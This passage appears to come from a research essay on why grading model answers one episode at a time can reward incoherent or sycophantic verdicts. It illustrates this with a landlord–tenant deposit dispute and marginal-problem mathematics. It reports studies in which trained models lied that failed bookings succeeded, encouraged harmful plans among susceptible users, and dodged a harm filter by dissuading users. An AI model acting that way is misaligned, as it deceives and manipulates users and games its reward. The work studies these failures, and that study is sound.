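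Suppose users ask a model the three questions in separate episodes, and each answer scores the share of graders who agree with it. The majority's incoherent set scores 2/3 on each question, for a total of 2, while no coherent set scores more than 5/3. If the developer first reduces each vote to a single majority label, the incoherent set scores 3 and the best coherent set scores 2. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote in this way. Even without that step, a reward model trained on comparisons would, in the ideal case, rank each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. When the only alternatives are yes and no, the majority's choice still ranks first.

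This is worse than the tie over the carpet, where contradiction did not lower the score. Here every coherent policy scores lower than an incoherent one, so more thorough training would bring the model closer to the contradiction. This happens even though no one flattered a user or made a careless judgment.

Other voting rules have the same problem. List and Pettit set three conditions on a rule for combining people's judgments. The rule must accept any combination of individually coherent opinions, treat all the people alike, and decide every question in the same way, using only the opinions on that question. They prove that no such rule always produces a complete and coherent set of answers. Requiring a two-thirds majority doesn't avoid the problem. Ordinary grading with several graders comes close to meeting the conditions, since it settles each prompt by the votes on that prompt and uses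 one method throughout.

Each way to avoid the problem gives up one of the conditions. Graders might come to agree more, perhaps through written guidelines. With an odd number of graders, majority voting is safe if the graders can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands to one side of everyone who says no. The middle grader then agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's answers are as coherent as that grader's.

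A developer could instead give one grader the final say. No single person could grade the nearly one million tasks that Reflection AI used, but a judge model could. But the judge would also work through separate episodes, so someone would have to show that its verdicts are consistent with each other.

The remaining option is to have the graders vote only on the two conditions and work out the conclusion from those votes. In the table, this gives the conclusion that the tenant owes money, although two of the three graders think otherwise. Someone must also say in advance that the three questions belong together, and that statement is a declared relation.

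### Does one correct answer per prompt solve the problem?

When a grader rewards only correct answers to questions of fact, the highest-scoring answers are consistent with each other, because all true answers can be true together. The same applies to probabilities. A borderline carpet may have no clear verdict, but it can have a correct probability. Suppose arbitrators decide for the tenant in 60% of cases like this one and for the landlord in the rest, and the grader penalises each forecast by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is 60% for the tenant and 40% for the landlord, whoever asks, and the two add up to 100%.

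Real training usually stops short of the optimum. Skalse and Abate therefore think it more informative to ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones that training finds. The Brier score does not rank imperfect forecasts by their coherence. Suppose the model tells the tenant he has a 70% chance of winning and tells the landlord she has a 50% chance. Both forecasts are ten points too high, and they add up to 120%. If the model told the landlord 30% instead, that forecast would be ten points too low and the total would be a coherent 100%. Each forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25 in either case, so grading them separately pulls each one towards the truth but does not favour the coherent pair.

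Accuracy does limit how often two answers can contradict each other. When they contradict each other about a fact, at least one is wrong, so the rate of contradiction cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. If a model gives the wrong verdict to 5% of landlords and 5% of tenants, their verdicts conflict at most 10% of the time. The rate could also be zero, if the model gave both sides the same wrong verdicts. As grades improve, the maximum rate of contradiction falls.

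Forecasting systems show how far a capable model can fall short of the optimum. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, with access to a news search. They had another model write variants of each forecasting question, such as its exact opposite, and gave GPT-5.1 each variant separately. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. The average squared error in this sum was 0.047, so the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points, even though every question had, or would have, a single true outcome.

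Part of this incoherence was due to chance. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten independent forecasts for each question, still without comparing different questions, accuracy improved by 6.6%. Violations of the rule that one forecast must be at least as high as another fell by 53%, and violations of the rules about totals fell by 42%. Improving each answer separately therefore removed roughly half of the incoherence. The rest remained, presumably because the model makes some systematic errors that depend on how the question is asked.

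With promises and recommendations, a single best answer can cause the clash. If nine o'clock is the most convenient time for each tenant who wants to book the lift on moving day, a grader who considers one tenant at a time will give "nine o'clock" the top mark in every episode. The only optimal policy is then to send everyone to the lift at once. A sensible policy would spread the tenants over the morning, perhaps at random, but separate rewards can't make that the only optimal policy, because if mixing several answers is optimal, so is giving any one of them every time. Skalse and Abate make the same point about playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

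### What shared weights might do

The assumption most open to challenge is that a policy can choose its answer to each prompt independently. Halpern and colleagues state it explicitly when they derive their formula for the best policy. A real model produces every answer with the same weights, so a training update after the landlord's episode also affects the answer the tenant gets.

One network might work out a verdict from the description of the carpet and adapt only the practical advice to the person asking. Another might let the person's interest affect the verdict as well. If either verdict earns 1, both networks score 2, so the grades cannot favour the first. Training might still favour it if it is simpler to learn or closer to the orderly picture of the world that the model got from its training text. The proof therefore shows that separate grades cannot select for coherence, but models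 trained on them may still be coherent.

When users grade their own answers, the second network can score 2.0 and the first only 1.6, so shared weights would have to produce agreement despite the grades. Shared weights could keep the model to one verdict if it couldn't tell a landlord from a tenant. But to give suitable advice, the model needs to know who is asking, so its verdict can also depend on that.

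The best direct test of this comes from forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions drawn from news reports, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The model gave an answer and a probability $q$ that it was right. The reward was $2 - (1-q)^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, so an answer given with 60% confidence earned 1.84 if right and −0.36 if wrong. Another 2,000 questions had yes-or-no answers. No part of the reward compared forecasts for different questions.

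The researchers then measured coherence with ten kinds of check on yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028. The scores below are based on the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities, so lower is better.

| Check | What it requires | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
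| Consequence | An event is no likelier than something it implies | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| And | "A and B" fits the forecasts for A and for B | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Or | "A or B" fits the forecasts for A and for B | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Nine of the ten checks improved, although nobody had trained for any of them. On a second, statistical measure, seven improved and the overall gain was 4%. The paper's main text gives larger gains, 44% and 19%, but the detailed results don't support them. Still, the improvement on paraphrases is encouraging for the landlord and the tenant, who are in effect asking the same question framed in two ways.

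The reason coherence improved is less clear. Greater accuracy could explain it, since the truth is coherent, but a model with a more orderly picture of the future should not have got worse at negation, which is among the simplest of the ten relations. A general lowering of probabilities might explain some of the pattern. A forecaster that answered 10% to every question would pass the paraphrase, consequence, "and" and "or" checks perfectly, but it would fail negation badly, because its probabilities for an event and its opposite would add up to only 20%. Lower probabilities can't be the full explanation, since Chandak and colleagues found real gains in accuracy on their open-ended questions. Even so, progress on some checks may be weak evidence of progress on the others.

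Those forecasts were also graded against outcomes from one world, so the targets were consistent with each other from the start. This makes the experiment good evidence of what happens when a grader knows the truth, as in the last column of the table for the carpet. It gives much less reason to expect agreement when graders would accept either verdict, or when they reward the one the user hoped for.

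Coherence imposed from outside the model seems to spread less well. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), the source of the ten checks, also describes a method that adjusts forecasts a model has already made so that they satisfy a chosen relation. The adjusted forecasts did better on the chosen relations, but not reliably on others, and they were not reliably more accurate. However, the method did not change the model's weights, so any improvement could not spread through them.

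## Telling each user what suits them

A grader can check a forecast against what happened, which doesn't depend on who asked. Advice about a dispute often has no such outcome to check, and the person grading it may be one of the parties. Companies still have good reasons to use these ratings, because they are free and users who like the answers tend to come back. The carpet calculation assumed that users give unwelcome answers lower ratings. Experiments are needed to find out whether real users do this, and whether models trained on their ratings start to tell each side what it hopes to hear.

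### What a model learns from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effect on models with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. In most of the experiments, a second copy of the model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely. This method needs only single answers marked good or bad, which suits chatbot ratings because people rarely rate two answers to the same question. After each round of training, the updated model conversed with the users again. Each rating covered a single conversation, so all the grades were per-episode.

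The researchers first assumed that every user would reward the model for giving in. Within a few rounds of training, the model changed markedly. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence. It learned to tell people that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had returned an error they couldn't see. On political questions, it learned to infer the user's opinion from the wording and agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was. Such agreement was already common before training and became more so. The model would have told two users with opposite opinions that each was right, and both would have given it a thumbs-up.

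Most people would not reward a chatbot for supporting harmful plans, so the researchers also tried a mixed population for the therapy conversations. Some users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for supporting such plans. The rest were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while advising everyone else properly. One trained model responded differently to two descriptions of a user that differed only in character traits. The result also held when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible. As the theory of separate grades would predict, a model earned the highest total by giving each kind of user what that kind rewarded.

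Williams and colleagues then ran two standard sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. The trained models often scored no worse than the original, and with 2% of users susceptible the difference disappeared. This is partly because, if a model behaves badly with 2% of people and normally with the rest, the overall share of bad replies rises by only two percentage points. The tests also used general prompts, which probably lacked the cues the models had learned to respond to. A tester could have found the behaviour by describing the same problem as two kinds of user and comparing the replies, but a score averaged over separate answers doesn't include that comparison.

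The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had a judge model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge model found little wrong with any single conversation of this kind.

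The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so these experiments show what such training can produce but not how often it does so in practice. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues point out that paid graders should be harder to exploit because the model usually knows nothing about them. However, a landlord's prompt reveals what the landlord would like to hear. A grader who tries to judge the answer from the landlord's standpoint, as OpenAI's labelers were meant to, might pass some of that preference on to the model.

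### The update that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the closest real-world parallel, though a much messier one. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

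Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and staff spent time talking to it. Safety tests focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. A small number of customers also tried the update, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the chatbot. The automated results were generally good and the customers liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

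The customer trial would have been especially poor at catching contradictions between users, because it added up the reactions of people who each saw only their own answers. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. The case is weaker evidence about thumbs ratings in particular, because the company changed several things at once and did not publish a test of how much each contributed to the problem.

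### How much people prefer agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often models side with the people who consult them and how those people react in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). The study covered eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. On general advice questions, human respondents endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average, which appears to mean percentage points.

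The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all of the chosen posts, but the models still affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. A third set of prompts described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

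In three experiments with 2,405 participants, the researchers then compared replies that affirmed a person's actions with replies that disapproved of them. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who had the affirming chatbot were about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in a conflict.

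Participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the affirming model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. This makes approval a biased grade, because users give higher ratings to answers that take their side. A careless grader's mistakes, by contrast, might cancel out over many answers.

The bias is smaller than the one in the carpet example, though. Rated quality differed by between about half a point and a full point on a seven-point scale, or 8% to 15% of the scale's range, whereas the example used a gap of 40%. With the same formula and strength of training, gaps of that size would raise the rate of conflicting verdicts from 50% to between 52% and 56%, compared with 79% in the example. If the training favoured high grades four times as strongly, the rate would be between 71% and 91%. A mild preference among users can therefore strongly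 affect a model when developers optimise hard for it. Thumbs ratings may behave differently from the survey questions in the experiments.

Users can't easily notice the bias. Participants often described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair". The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and no participant saw what the models would have told that person.

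### One conflict from both sides

A model that affirms people whom Reddit readers blamed may just have laxer standards than the readers. To show that it sides with whoever is asking, a tester has to present the same conflict from both sides, as *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does.

The researchers began with forum posts in which readers had judged the writer not at fault. GPT-4o picked out the posts in which the other person was clearly in the wrong and rewrote each from that person's point of view. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to stop sharing his phone's location with his jealous girlfriend. In the rewritten version, she asks whether she was wrong to want him to keep sharing it. The researchers gave each model 1,591 such pairs, one story at a time, and told it to say only whether the writer was at fault. They then counted the pairs in which the model cleared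 both people. The declared relation here is that two prompts describing one conflict should not both receive the answer "not at fault".

On average, the eleven models broke this rule in 48% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, at 15% each, followed by GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. The highest rate was 68%, for Meta's small Llama-3-8B. Size made no consistent difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model broke the rule in 67% of pairs, and the larger of the two Mistral models did worse than the smaller.

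The score has three limitations. First, forum readers can also decide that nobody is at fault, but the models had no such option. A model that found nobody at fault could only clear both people, and those two answers would be coherent. The researchers reduced this problem by selecting conflicts with a clear wrongdoer, but they may not have removed it. Second, the test doesn't penalize blaming both askers, so a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score. Third, each model answered each prompt only once, so chance may have affected the results. A model that ignored the stories and cleared 69% of people at random would also clear both sides in about 48% of pairs.

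*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) largely settled the question of chance. Most researchers reach models through an application programming interface (API), a connection for software developers. The public mostly uses chat websites and apps, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters or memory. Klem and Peters sent 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs to four models by both routes. On the chat websites, they asked each question three times, each in a new conversation.

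| Model | Both sides cleared, API | Both sides cleared, chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

On the chat websites, a pair had the same outcome all three times in 91.4% of cases, so most of the contradictions were stable responses to the two stories, not accidents of sampling. Three of the four models cleared both sides about twice as often on their websites as through their APIs, while DeepSeek did so just over half as often. Klem and Peters suggest that the websites' instructions to be warm and supportive may explain the general pattern, but their design could not test this. For DeepSeek, they suggest that its development in China may have led to more emphasis on social harmony. This is even more speculative, since DeepSeek's API had the highest rate of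 all.

A company that measured ChatGPT-5.3 only through the API would have reported less than half the rate that landlords and tenants could encounter on the website. The researchers collected the website answers between April 30 and May 18, 2026, and companies change these products often, so the figures may not hold for other periods.

### What a user profile changes

Many chatbots can now store facts about a user and draw on them later, which gives the model more information about what each person would like to hear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawn update, argued that a single default personality could not suit all 500 million weekly users. That is a fair point about tone, but the landlord and the tenant need the same view of the carpet stain, even if each wants a different manner.

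In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tried to separate changes in the manner of AI replies from changes in their substance. They created 500 user profiles by randomly combining traits such as age, job, education and personality. They gave nine models the same questions with and without a profile, without telling the models how to use the profile. A judge model compared each pair of replies on several scales.

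A user profile made the models' replies more comforting and more hesitant on 250 Reddit conflicts in which readers had blamed the writer. It did not significantly change how far the models accepted the writer's account or whom they held responsible. On general advice questions, profiles made the models more willing to challenge how the user had framed the problem, often by pointing to something in the user's character.

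Profiles had the opposite effect in debates. When the model had already taken a position and the user disagreed, a profile made its reply more open to the user's view. Kelley and Riedl also ran longer, ten-round debates between two copies of one model, Qwen3-235B. The defending copy abandoned its position significantly more often when the challenger based its arguments on its supposed personal experience. For the deposit dispute, this suggests that a stored profile alone might have little effect on the verdict, while a landlord who keeps arguing from twenty years of letting flats might change it.

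The profiles were invented, and a real store of past conversations would contain much more, including what the user had already said about the dispute. The study also compared replies with and without a profile, not replies to the two sides of a conflict. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat users differently because training rewarded it for doing so, whereas Kelley and Riedl tested models as their developers had released them. Profiles had little effect on blame in those models, but they might have more after further training on users' ratings.

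### The story, the tone or the training

When a model clears both sides, it may be responding properly to two different stories, as it would if the landlord described a new carpet and the tenant an old one. The rewriting in ELEPHANT added to such differences. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short audit of the benchmark, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but a substantial rate remained, so the missing details explain only some of the contradictions.

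Even a faithful rewrite changes both who is asking and how the story is told. A tester can separate these effects by having each person submit both accounts. The tenant would ask once with their own description and once with the landlord's, labelled as the landlord's, and the landlord would do the same. If the verdict depends on the account and not on who submits it, the model is responding to the evidence it was given. If the verdict on the same account changes with the person submitting it, the model is favouring the user. ELEPHANT's main test cannot distinguish between these explanations because each person submits only their own account.

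In a further ELEPHANT experiment, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the person in the story was no longer obviously the user. They measured how often the model cleared both sides when it had to give a verdict, and how often it emotionally validated both sides when it could reply freely.

| Model | Cleared both: first person | Cleared both: third person | Validated both: first person | Validated both: third person |
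|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

The comforting language mostly went away, but the verdicts hardly changed. This counts against the view that models contradict themselves to please the user, and suggests that much of the effect comes from siding with whoever is at the centre of the story. The experiment doesn't prove this, since the model may still have guessed that this person was the user. On another set of prompts, two of the models sometimes addressed the reader as "you" even after the rewriting.

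If the story matters most, having a model state the facts its verdict assumes may help the landlord and the tenant more than training it to flatter less.

A model can show *politeness* to both sides without contradicting itself, for example by telling a landlord that it is upsetting to find a stain and telling the tenant that it is upsetting to lose a deposit. ELEPHANT found that models validated both sides in 60% of pairs, but this figure mixes ordinary sympathy with agreement, so on its own it is weak evidence about coherence. The figure also relies on a judge model. Klem and Peters checked a similar judge against two human readers, using replies to posts whose writers Reddit had blamed, and agreement was only modest. On the replies where the two readers agreed with each other, the readers found that 30% accepted the writer's framing, while the judge found 52%.

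The forced verdict is better evidence because sympathetic wording can't blur the answer and no judge is needed to interpret it. But people don't usually ask chatbots for one-word answers. In the *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as tacit approval. The landlord might therefore leave a vague but sympathetic conversation believing that the chatbot agreed with him, even though it said nothing that contradicts what it told the tenant.

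A model that changes its position in response to an argument can also look like it is flattering the user when it isn't. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models for their positions on 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed them arguments for different positions. When the new position was at most two points away, the models closed 30% to 50% of the gap. When it was four or more points away, they closed only 7% to 24%. A model that simply agreed with any view would have moved as readily towards distant positions. The pattern mostly disappeared on factual questions, where one model, Qwen-3.7-Max, didn't move at all.

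A verdict on a borderline carpet probably starts near the middle of the scale, so the landlord and the tenant might each be able to pull it their way with a moderate argument. To find out whether models respond to the argument or to the person making it, Wang and Koch attributed the same position to the user, another AI or the model's own earlier answer. Models were generally more influenced by a position presented as their own, which fits a tendency to be consistent better than a tendency to please. The same method would work for the deposit dispute, with one argument about carpet wear attributed to the landlord, the tenant and a neutral surveyor in turn.

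The least settled question is when the tendency arises. Models first learn from human writing, in which supportive replies to one-sided stories are common, so they may side with the storyteller before anyone trains them on ratings. Williams and colleagues say it remains unclear how much of the tendency comes from this earlier stage. They compared models before and after training on ratings and found that this training can create or strengthen the behaviour. The comparison doesn't show where existing chatbots got the tendency, because the starting model had already been through instruction and safety training.

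Human preference data show the same tendency, but only weakly. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,445 advice questions from three widely used collections and found emotional validation in 38% of the preferred answers and 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred answers were also slightly more likely to be indirect (58% against 54%), but no more likely to accept the user's framing. Strong training could amplify differences of four or five percentage points, but they hardly explain why some models clear both sides two thirds of the time.

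A developer could settle this by saving a copy of one model after each stage of training: the initial learning from text, the example answers, and the training on ratings. Giving every copy the same pairs of stories would show when the contradictions appeared. At the last stage, the developer could train two copies that differed only in whether users' ratings counted towards the grade. Any difference between those two would be due to the users' ratings. The April 2025 update could not show the effect of those ratings because so much else changed at the same time.

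## When parts that agree fit no single whole

Most of the contradictions described so far appear when a tester compares two answers. Some sets of answers pass every such comparison and still do not fit together. Mathematicians study this difficulty as the marginal problem, which *On Random Classical Marginal Problems with Applications to Quantum Information Theory* (Jha and Nechita, 2024) traces back to at least 1940. A marginal is the probability distribution of some of the variables, taken from a distribution over all of them. The marginal problem is to determine whether given distributions over overlapping groups of variables are all marginals of a single distribution over all the variables. If they are, they are called compatible.

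### Three flatmates, two at a time

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal shared the flat with the stained carpet. Each pair asks a chatbot, in a separate episode, who should pay. All three prompts give the same account of the evening the stain appeared, and each contains two yes-or-no questions, asking whether each member of the pair is responsible. Both could be responsible, or neither could be. The account doesn't settle who is responsible, and the chatbot always blames exactly one member of the pair, choosing each half the time.

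The distributions for any two episodes agree on the person they share. Ben appears once with Ana and once with Cal, and the chatbot blames him half the time in both episodes. The same is true for Ana and for Cal.

Now look for one distribution over all three answers. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns. In two of these, everyone gets the same answer and no pair differs. In the other six, one person's answer differs from the other two, so exactly two pairs differ. All three pairs can never differ, because with only two possible answers, two of the three people must get the same one. Whatever probabilities the eight patterns have, therefore,

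$$P(A \neq B) + P(B \neq C) + P(A \neq C) \le 2$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the answers about Ana, Ben and Cal. The chatbot's three figures add up to 3, so no joint distribution exists. The closest one can get, treating the pairs alike, is to give each of the six mixed patterns a probability of 1/6. Each person is still to blame half the time, but each pair gets opposite answers with probability 2/3 instead of 1. No joint distribution can do better for all three pairs at once, since three numbers that add up to at most 2 cannot all exceed 2/3.

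Real figures would be less tidy, but a tester could still check them. Jha and Nechita report that the marginals for three yes-or-no questions asked in pairs are compatible exactly when they satisfy sixteen inequalities. Twelve only require that no combination of answers within a pair has a negative probability. The other four are the inequality above and three of the form $P(A \neq C) \le P(A \neq B) + P(B \neq C)$, one for each choice of the pair on the left. If the chatbot gave opposite answers 60% of the time in every pair, the total would be 180% and a joint distribution would exist. At 70%, the total would be 210% and no joint distribution would exist.

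The failure also occurs without extreme numbers. If every question has a one-half chance of a yes, and each pair's rate of opposite answers is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 100%, a joint distribution fits all three pairs only one time in three. A chatbot's rates are not random in this way, so this result does not estimate how often real models fail.

*Entropic Inequalities and Marginal Problems* (Fritz and Chaves, 2011) describes a version with three coins that a person can toss only two at a time. Two of the pairs always match and the third never does. The paper concludes that either the tosses contain a systematic error or a coin's result depends on which other coin is tossed with it. Such dependence would be strange for a coin but is ordinary for a chatbot, which reads the whole prompt before it answers, so seeing two names may lead it to pick one of them.

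If the chatbot's marginals were compatible, it would behave as if it drew one complete opinion about all three flatmates at the start of each episode and then reported the part the prompt asked for. Its answers rule this out, so whatever varies from episode to episode cannot be a complete opinion about who is responsible.

### Gluing a chain

Now leave out the episode about Ana and Cal. The two remaining episodes form a chain, Ana to Ben to Cal, and one formula glues them together:

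$$P(a,b,c) = \frac{P(a,b)\,P(b,c)}{P(b)}$$

We can draw from this distribution by drawing the answers about Ana and Ben from their episode, then drawing the answer about Cal from the other episode, using only the cases where Ben's answer matches the one already drawn. Summing the formula over Cal's possible answers gives $P(a,b)$, and summing over Ana's gives $P(b,c)$. This works only if both episodes give the same $P(b)$, which is why the overlaps have to agree. The expression is zero wherever $P(b)$ is zero.

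With the figures above, the formula gives "yes, no, yes" and "no, yes, no" a probability of one half each, so Ana and Cal always get the same answer. But in their own episode they always get opposite answers. Adding that episode closes the chain into a loop, and no joint distribution fits all the episodes.

With less extreme figures, more than one joint distribution can fit. If Ana and Ben get opposite answers 80% of the time, and so do Ben and Cal, the formula gives Ana and Cal opposite answers 32% of the time. Other joint distributions that fit the same two episodes give figures anywhere from 0 to 40%. In the formula's distribution, Ana's answer adds no information about Cal's once Ben's is known. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) shows that this is also the joint distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so it adds as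 few assumptions as possible to the two episodes.

The same method works for longer chains and branching trees. Each question can be drawn as a dot, with a line between any two questions that share an episode. If the lines form no closed loop, pairs that agree on their overlaps always have a joint distribution. If the lines do form a loop, some choice of probabilities will agree on every overlap but have no joint distribution.

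### Which groupings are safe

When episodes contain more than two questions, it is less obvious what counts as a loop. Nikolai Vorob'ev, a mathematician working on coalition games, found the general condition in the early 1960s. Agreement on the overlaps guarantees a joint distribution, whatever the probabilities are, exactly when the groups of questions are acyclic. Xu and Cabello (2018), in *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility*, note that he first published this theorem without a proof, and that he and several others later proved it independently.

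A simple elimination procedure, which the mathematician Ronald Graham devised in 1979, defines "acyclic". Write down the groups and apply two rules for as long as either of them applies:

1. If a question appears in only one group, delete the question.
2. If every question in one group also appears in another group, delete the first group.

The groups are acyclic if nothing is left at the end. The order of the steps makes no difference to the result.

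| Groups of questions | What the procedure does | Acyclic? |
|---|---|---|
| AB, BC | Deletes A and C, then one of the two copies of B, then the other | Yes |
| AB, BC, AC | Stops at once, since each question is in two groups and no group is inside another | No |
| ABX, BCY, ACZ | Deletes X, Y and Z, then stops at AB, BC, AC | No |
| AB, BC, AC, ABC | Deletes the three pairs, which lie inside ABC, then A, B and C | Yes |
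| AB, BC, CD, DA | Stops at once | No |

The third row follows an example in *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (Budroni, Miklin and Chaves, 2016). Giving each episode an extra question of its own doesn't remove the loop, because only shared questions matter. The paper also shows that adding a group with all the shared questions makes the collection acyclic.

That doesn't fix the answers about the flatmates. If a fourth episode asked about all three people together, its answers would have some distribution over the eight patterns, but no such distribution matches the earlier answers for all three pairs. The new answers would therefore disagree with the old ones on at least one pair, and comparing the overlap would reveal it. For example, a chatbot that blamed exactly one of the three, each equally often, would blame Ben a third of the time in the new episode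 and half the time in the old ones.

The proof that acyclic groups are safe runs the elimination backwards. This gives an order for putting the groups back in which each new group shares questions with the earlier ones only through a single earlier group. Start with one group and glue on the next:

$$P_{\text{new}} = \frac{P_{\text{so far}} \times P_{\text{next group}}}{P_{\text{overlap}}}$$

The distribution built so far matches every earlier group exactly, including the one that contains the overlap with the next group. By assumption, the next group agrees with that earlier group on the overlap, so it also agrees with the distribution built so far. We can therefore add it just as we did for the chain. This leaves the earlier groups unchanged, so we can repeat the step until every group is included.

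For the other direction, Atserias and Kolaitis show that whenever the procedure gets stuck, the groups contain one of two basic shapes if we ignore some of the questions. The first is a ring of four or more questions in which each group consists of two neighbours. Suppose the chatbot gives both questions in a group the same answer, except in one group, where it gives them opposite answers. A single set of answers to all the questions would then have to change exactly once around the ring and still end where it started, which is impossible.

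In the second shape there are three or more questions, and each group leaves out exactly one of them. The three flatmates are the smallest case. Now suppose there are four flatmates who each had two keys, and in each episode the chatbot says how many keys each of three flatmates returned. In three of the episodes its numbers always add up to 0, 3 or 6, and in the fourth they always add up to 1 or 4. Within each episode, all combinations with an allowed total are equally likely. Any two episodes share two flatmates, and both give all nine combinations of those flatmates' numbers the same probability, so every overlap agrees. But adding up the four totals counts each flatmate's keys three times, so the sum should be a multiple of three. The chatbot's answers always make it one more than a multiple of three, so the episodes can't fit together even though each covers three of the four questions.

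To complete the proof, the chatbot gives each ignored question the same fixed answer every time, which leaves the conflict as it was.

### Database tables and plain claims

In 1983 Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis, apparently unaware of Vorob'ev's work, found the same condition while studying when several database tables with shared columns could all come from one large table. Such a table records which combinations of values occur but not how often. Atserias and Kolaitis prove one theorem that covers Vorob'ev's case and theirs, along with tables that count repeated rows. The theorem requires little more than that values can be added and multiplied, and that two nonzero values never give zero.

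The triangle therefore doesn't depend on percentages. A tester could make a table for each pair, listing every combination of answers the chatbot ever gives. The table for Ana and Ben would have two rows, "yes, no" and "no, yes", and so would the tables for the other two pairs. The three tables agree on every shared column, since each person sometimes gets a yes and sometimes a no, but no single table covering all three people can match all of them.

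A table with those two rows means that exactly one of Ana and Ben is responsible. Suppose the chatbot makes that claim outright in one episode, then makes the same claim about Ben and Cal in another and about Ana and Cal in a third. Any two of these claims could be true together, but not all three. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the same three claims to show why checking in pairs cannot certify a set as consistent.

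This problem cannot arise if a chatbot has a fixed verdict on each person. If it always blamed Ben and always cleared Ana and Cal, the three verdicts would form a coherent whole. The triangle arises only if the chatbot's answers vary or it makes claims that connect two questions without settling either.

Checking larger groups of claims doesn't remove the problem, as another of He and colleagues' constructions shows. Suppose four tenants each have a parking space in a yard with only three, and the chatbot makes six claims, one for each pair of tenants, saying that the two have different spaces. Any five of these claims can be true together, because the two tenants in the remaining claim can share a space. All six can't be true, because four tenants can't have different spaces when there are only three. A checker that read every set of five claims would therefore find no fault. If the number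 of tenants increases and there is always one fewer space than tenants, the number of claims that must be checked together to expose the conflict grows without limit.

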